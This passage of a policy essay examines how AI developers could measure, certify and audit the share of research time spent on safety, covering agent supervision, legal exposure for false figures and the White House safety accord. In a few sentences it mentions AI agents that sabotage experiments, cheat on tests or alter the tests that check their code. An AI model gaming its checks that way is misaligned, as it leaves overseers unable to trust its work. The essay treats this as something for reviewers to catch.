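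Few people could reconstruct those 36 minutes at the end of the week, especially if they switched between agents every few minutes. A random-moment question is easier to answer, such as "Which agent's work were you reading or thinking about at 2:40?" A researcher who was reading a paper while all four agents ran would name the paper. Some of the programmers in METR's follow-up study had trouble reporting their time because they did other things while their agents ran. Agents that run overnight don't add to anyone's hours until somebody looks at the results.

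Some supervision serves all the agents at once, such as writing instructions that each of them must follow. The company should report that time as shared rather than invent a split, as it should for other work with shared purposes.

Supervision also creates a new opportunity to relabel product work as safety, because watching what an AI agent does sounds like safety work and sometimes is. Suppose a company's researchers spend 20 percent of their time on safety and 80 percent on product, and they spend 40 percent of the product time reviewing agents' output. Counting all of that review as safety would raise the company's safety share from 20 to 52 percent.

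A sensible rule is to record time spent supervising an agent in the same category as the agent's project. Checking an agent's code for a shopping feature is product work, even if the check finds a serious bug. But a review meant specifically to catch agents that sabotage experiments or cheat on tests is safety work, whatever the agents are building. Engineers who read an agent's code will often look for both ordinary bugs and sabotage or cheating, and they should record that time as shared-purpose.

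### The case for counting human hours

Human hours would still matter a great deal if judgment is the bottleneck in research. OpenAI wrote in September that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of its agents' output. Over the previous six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention.

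Evidence from outside OpenAI supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* reports that in October 2026 the group found that the best models reliably handled well-defined tasks from its own work but failed at the more open-ended parts. *Our latest work* reports that in November Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard it sets for employees. These tests covered a research group's work rather than model development, but choosing what to investigate is part of both.

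If judgment is scarce, the safety researcher in the example may not be short of AI, and raising their budget from $500 to $4,500 a day might mostly give them more output to check. OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to become the bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues expect human labor to become more valuable before full automation, because AI makes each person more productive.

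Checking takes human time as well. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, The Rundown AI reports. A large volume of AI-generated safety research could be similarly burdensome to check, with less help from formal proofs. Hours would still be an imperfect measure of oversight, because a reviewer may spend less time on a task but concentrate harder.

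### The case that hours no longer measure investment

The opposing argument is that an hour of research is no longer a stable unit. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It asked AI models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, 8 percent of the contributors' days in the second quarter of 2026 contained more than 24 hours of work, up from 2 percent a year earlier. A timesheet would record each of those as an ordinary working day.

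Epoch AI regards its estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers without AI would build less or build differently. METR similarly distinguishes speed from value. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would otherwise have taken much longer, but the dashboard may not matter much to the project. So a workday that produces what would take 24 hours without AI isn't necessarily worth three ordinary workdays.

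OpenAI's researchers evidently think the difference is large. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. But the trade was hypothetical, and the programmers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated how much AI helped them.

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 is stronger evidence, because METR looked at results. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the company's historical rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But the assessment had no control group, as The Rundown AI points out, and Anthropic blacked out much of what METR considered its most useful evidence. Faster progress on clearly defined tasks may also not extend to research with vaguer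 goals.

Human judgment may not stay scarce either. OpenAI researchers interviewed for the company's November post complained about agents' judgment and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their advantage in coming up with ideas would last.

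Hours can understate or overstate a company's safety effort once agents do much of the work. If agents took over most of a company's safety testing, its evaluators might run three times as many tests in half the time. Safety's share of human hours would fall even though the company was testing more. The company in the example could also promise to spend half its research hours on safety, keep that promise, and still devote 90 percent of its AI use to product.

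The case for counting hours is persuasive for choosing research questions and checking results, but much weaker for writing code or running routine tests, where agents can replace a lot of human time. A company should therefore publish safety's share of hours and its share of AI use side by side. In the example, readers would see that safety work used about $63 of AI per human hour and product work about $563. Neither the combined 28 percent nor the 50 percent would show that difference.

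## Signing, checking and the consequences of a false figure

A developer could in good faith publish a wrong figure for safety's share of hours, for the same reasons universities did. This table sets out a proposed procedure that would make errors less likely and easier to find. No AI developer appears to follow one like it, and no law requires it. The table uses the invented company with 400 researchers, which estimates its safety share by asking all of them what they were doing at random moments.

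| Step | What the company does | University failure it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Publishes its categories, with examples, before the quarter starts | Scripps allegedly never told staff how to classify time spent on grant applications |
| Total | Counts all paid work as 100 percent, including evenings and contractors' time | A Johns Hopkins researcher allegedly billed for more than 100 percent of their time |
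| Plan | Enters each person's expected split in advance | At Riverside, auditors concluded that estimates had become the final charges |
| Prompt records | Asks about random moments, and collects weekly records from anyone on loan to another team | Five of George Mason's annual forms were more than 300 days late |
| Reconciliation | Compares its list of researchers with payroll every quarter | Irvine couldn't reconcile its accounts with the spending it had reported |
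| Signature | Has each team lead confirm the work they supervised | Riverside's investigators signed with too little information, according to auditors |
| Change log | Records who changed an entry, when and why | Riverside's staff explained transfers with phrases such as "to correct an error" |
| Testing | Has auditors from outside the research division check a random sample | Harvard's public health school allegedly failed to review disputed timekeeping promptly |
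| Range | Reports shared-purpose work separately | A Harvard team allegedly split its time evenly among grants, whatever it had done |

The company can compare its records with the plan. George Mason's payroll system required each person's planned split to total 100 percent, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General, and an AI company could easily copy that rule. The company should hide the plan from researchers when it asks what they were doing, because some of them may otherwise repeat it.

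George Mason also shows that people can keep up with frequent records. Supervisors there had approved all 52 of the two-week timesheets in the auditors' sample, while some of the annual forms came back months late. The comparison slightly favors timesheets, because hourly staff probably needed an approved one to get paid.

Before signing, each team lead would see the team's random-moment answers, added up by category, next to the plan. With ten people and four answers each, chance alone could move a category by about 15 percentage points, so the lead can catch only large errors. Signing also needs a deadline with an automatic consequence. George Mason had a penalty for late forms but apparently never applied it. An AI company's software could leave a team's safety work out of the lower published figure until the lead signs.

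The change log is useful only if people can't tamper with it. The auditors warned that outsiders might be able to alter George Mason's payroll data, because the system lacked two-factor authentication and the university was slow to install security patches. At an AI company the bigger risk is an insider who wants a better number, so nobody in research, including the head of safety, should be able to edit the log.

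### A safety researcher on loan

Suppose the company lends an alignment researcher to the launch of a coding agent for six weeks of a 13-week quarter. The researcher works 60 hours a week on the launch and 40 hours a week in the other seven weeks, for a total of 640 hours. Of the 360 launch hours, 180 go to making the agent faster, 60 to testing whether it would help with cyberattacks, and 120 to stopping it from altering the tests that check its code.

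The launch manager reports the loan, so the researcher starts keeping weekly records. But nobody updates the plan, which still lists 100 percent alignment. The mistake doesn't show up in payroll, because the safety team pays the researcher's salary all quarter. The software finds the mismatch when it compares the plan with the weekly records.

The researcher has recorded the 120 hours as alignment. The launch manager considers them product work, because customers had complained about broken code, and refuses to sign.

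| Version | Alignment | Evaluation | Shared-purpose | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Researcher's record | 63% | 9% | 0% | 28% |
| Launch manager's view | 44% | 9% | 0% | 47% |
| Signed record | 44% | 9% | 19% | 28% |

The company's published definitions settle the argument by listing this kind of fix as shared-purpose. The launch manager signs for the six weeks and the researcher's usual lead signs for the other seven, because neither saw all of the work. Both can see how the full 100 percent of the researcher's time was reported, which the investigators in the payroll certification pilots could not. The signed record gives the researcher's safety share as 53 to 72 percent, the range between the manager's figure and the researcher's.

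If the definitions hadn't covered the task, someone outside research would have had to rule on it, write down the reason and add the task to the list for the next quarter. The same ruling would apply to every random-moment answer about that task.

One outdated plan hardly matters among 400 researchers. But if the company lent 30 safety researchers to the launch on similar terms and published the planned shares as results, it would overstate the lower figure by about 3.5 percentage points. Auditors who checked 50 of the 400 researchers at random would have about a 98 percent chance of picking at least one of the 30, though only a one in eight chance of picking any particular person.

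### Laws that might reach a false figure

A safety share rarely supports a claim for government money, so the False Claims Act would apply only in unusual cases, such as a federal contract that pays for a stated amount of safety research. Several other laws might apply, but no court or regulator appears to have penalized a developer for a false safety share.

Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026, which makes securities law more relevant. Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) bans false statements of material fact, and misleading half-truths, in connection with buying or selling securities. The rule also covers private companies' shares. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The SEC must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. Investors who sue must show the same, and that they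 relied on the statement and lost money because of it.

Proving a loss could be difficult. If a company claimed that 22 percent of its research time went to safety and the true figure was 12 percent, some investors would be alarmed. Others might be pleased that more of the staff had been working on products, and the share price might not fall.

The law is stricter about a company's registration statement. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue the company over a material falsehood in it without proving that anyone knew about the falsehood. Section 11 generally doesn't cover a blog post or a chief executive's essay. The chief executive and chief financial officer must also certify that, to their knowledge, each annual and quarterly report contains no untrue statement of material fact. If Anthropic put a safety share in its annual report, these officers' signatures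 would carry far more legal weight than a team lead's.

Judges often dismiss claims over vague boasts, so "a substantial fraction" of a company's efforts would be much harder to challenge than "22 percent." This gives companies a reason not to publish numbers. A company that publishes an estimate can protect itself by explaining its basis. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors if it omits important facts about how the company formed it. For an estimate of the share of effort spent on safety, those facts would probably include the definitions and the response rate.

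General warnings offer less protection. Anthropic's prospectus warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims," according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. That warning was about harm its AI might cause and wouldn't excuse a false account of how staff had already spent their time.

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. These awards are the closest equivalent to the reward Richard Schwiderski received in the Northwestern case.

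The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices in commerce, whether or not the company has shareholders. Its 1983 policy statement on deception defines these as claims or omissions likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent. It expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. If a developer advertised a safety share with no records to support it, the FTC could challenge the claim without working out the true share.

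This power is strongest when a company uses the figure to win customers, so the FTC can challenge a figure in a sales brochure much more easily than the same figure in testimony to legislators. For a first offense, the FTC usually gets an order to stop, and it can seek penalties if the company breaks the order.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Staff time isn't on that list, though documents about safeguards might show who worked on them.

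California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is narrower but deals directly with AI safety. It prohibits developers of the most powerful models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about their own management of that risk. The law defines a catastrophe, roughly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

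An invented figure for time spent testing whether models could help make biological weapons might break this rule, even if the figure never appeared in the company's published safety framework. An inflated figure for time spent on instruction following probably wouldn't. The law exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, so it shouldn't punish honest sampling error. Only the state attorney general can seek the fines. Duball mentions a class action against OpenAI that cites the act, but the case is about a hack and alleges a violation of California's computer fraud law.

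SB 53 also protects employees from retaliation if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies when they reasonably believe that their employer has violated the act or that its activities pose a catastrophic danger to the public, and report this to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

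The researcher on loan might qualify for this protection if their usual job includes managing such risks. A payroll analyst who noticed that someone had altered the records probably wouldn't. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law, but the analyst would need reason to think the false figure was illegal.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary safety agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

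- Internal controls monitor the abilities and alignment of models during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives reports from the auditors and the teams running the controls.

None of these layers covers staff time or spending. The external auditor assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended," as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). These controls apply to models and include measures to stop a model from hacking into other systems. An auditor could confirm that they all work without learning how many researchers the company had moved to a product launch.

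The accord would give a developer most of the people it needs to check a safety share. The internal team could do the quarterly reconciliation, the external auditor could test the random sample, and the board committee could ask why team leads hadn't signed. The developer would have to add these tasks voluntarily.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is supposed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so an auditor could start work a month before the company has standards to audit against. The companies will also aim to hold a board committee meeting by the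 end of January, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Outsiders may not see what the auditors find. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the auditors would report to company boards, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. The audits of Irvine and Riverside were useful to other universities largely because the government published them.

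Trump called the accord "morally binding," but the signatories announced no way to enforce it. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump also suggested a committee of about ten people would watch over the effort. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn the four steps into law over time.

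Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* argued that an earlier set of voluntary White House commitments, from 2023, would generate documents that could help the FTC police deceptive practices. The new audits could also produce such evidence. If a company advertised that an auditor had confirmed its safety share when the auditor had never examined it, the claim would be false whether or not the accord was binding.

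*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the FTC's chairman is also helping to lead the White House task force on AI. The dual role could keep the agency well informed about what companies have promised, or make it reluctant to embarrass companies the administration is working with.

### Burden and surveillance

Professors complained for decades that effort reports wasted their time, and AI researchers might say the same. For the invented company, the procedure would take roughly this much of their time each quarter:

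| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Random-moment answers | 1,600 answers, 1 minute each | 27 |
| Plans | 400 people, 5 minutes each | 33 |
| Signatures | 40 team leads, 30 minutes each | 20 |
| Weekly records | 30 people on loan for 6 weeks, 5 minutes a week | 15 |
| Sample checks | 50 checks, 30 minutes each | 25 |
| Total | | 120 |

Answering would take 400 people less than 0.1 percent of their working time in a quarter, although auditors and administrators would need many more hours. The objection is much stronger at a small company. With 20 researchers answering four times each, the margin of error could be almost 9 percentage points. Collecting 1,600 answers would mean interrupting each researcher 80 times a quarter, or more than once every working day. A company of that size would do better to publish a list of its safety projects and who worked on them.

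Researchers may worry more about how managers would use the records. A manager could look for people who seem idle, or try to work out who spent an afternoon talking to a regulator. The company could reduce this risk by letting only the auditors see individual answers and showing team leads only totals. It could also accept "private" as an answer and leave those moments out of the lower published figure.

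These protections have drawbacks. Two leads have to see the record of a researcher on loan, so it can't be anonymous. If the company deletes individual answers to protect privacy, later auditors can't recheck the result. Keeping the answers for a year, with a written ban on using them in performance reviews, seems a reasonable compromise. But researchers who distrust their employer may doubt that it will follow the ban, and so may give whatever answer seems safest.

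### Targets and results

Once a company promises a particular safety share, its managers have a reason to reach it in the easiest way. Published definitions and a range make relabeling easier to spot, but managers could also raise the share by shrinking the total. Suppose 88 full-time equivalents out of 400 researchers work on safety, which is 22 percent. If the company replaces 80 product researchers with outside contractors and doesn't count the contractors, the share rises to 27.5 percent with no additional safety work. The total should therefore include contractors, and the company should publish the number of full-time equivalents along with the percentage.

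A company could avoid the pressure by measuring its safety share without setting a target, but then outsiders would have no promise to hold it to. A fixed promise may also waste little. In Gan's model of how a developer divides its compute, committing to a constant safety share before knowing how well safety research works loses little, unless the safety work also advances capabilities. That exception is important because shared-purpose work often does advance them. The model also does not cover whether managers would report the share honestly.

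The last objection, which is correct, is that time spent on safety doesn't measure results. A team could spend a year on a method that fails, while two people with a good idea could make models much safer in a month. Signatures and audits can't fix this. A record of hours can still show whether a company assigned the people it said it would, much as an effort report can show whether a professor worked on a grant but not whether the research was good.

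Readers who care about results need other evidence, such as a list of safety studies the company commits to in advance, with the findings of each. Timing also matters because, in Gan's model, safety knowledge gained early reduces the danger at every later stage. If a company lends its safety researchers to a launch and makes up the hours afterwards, its yearly share of time spent on safety stays the same, but it has released the AI model with less safety work done.
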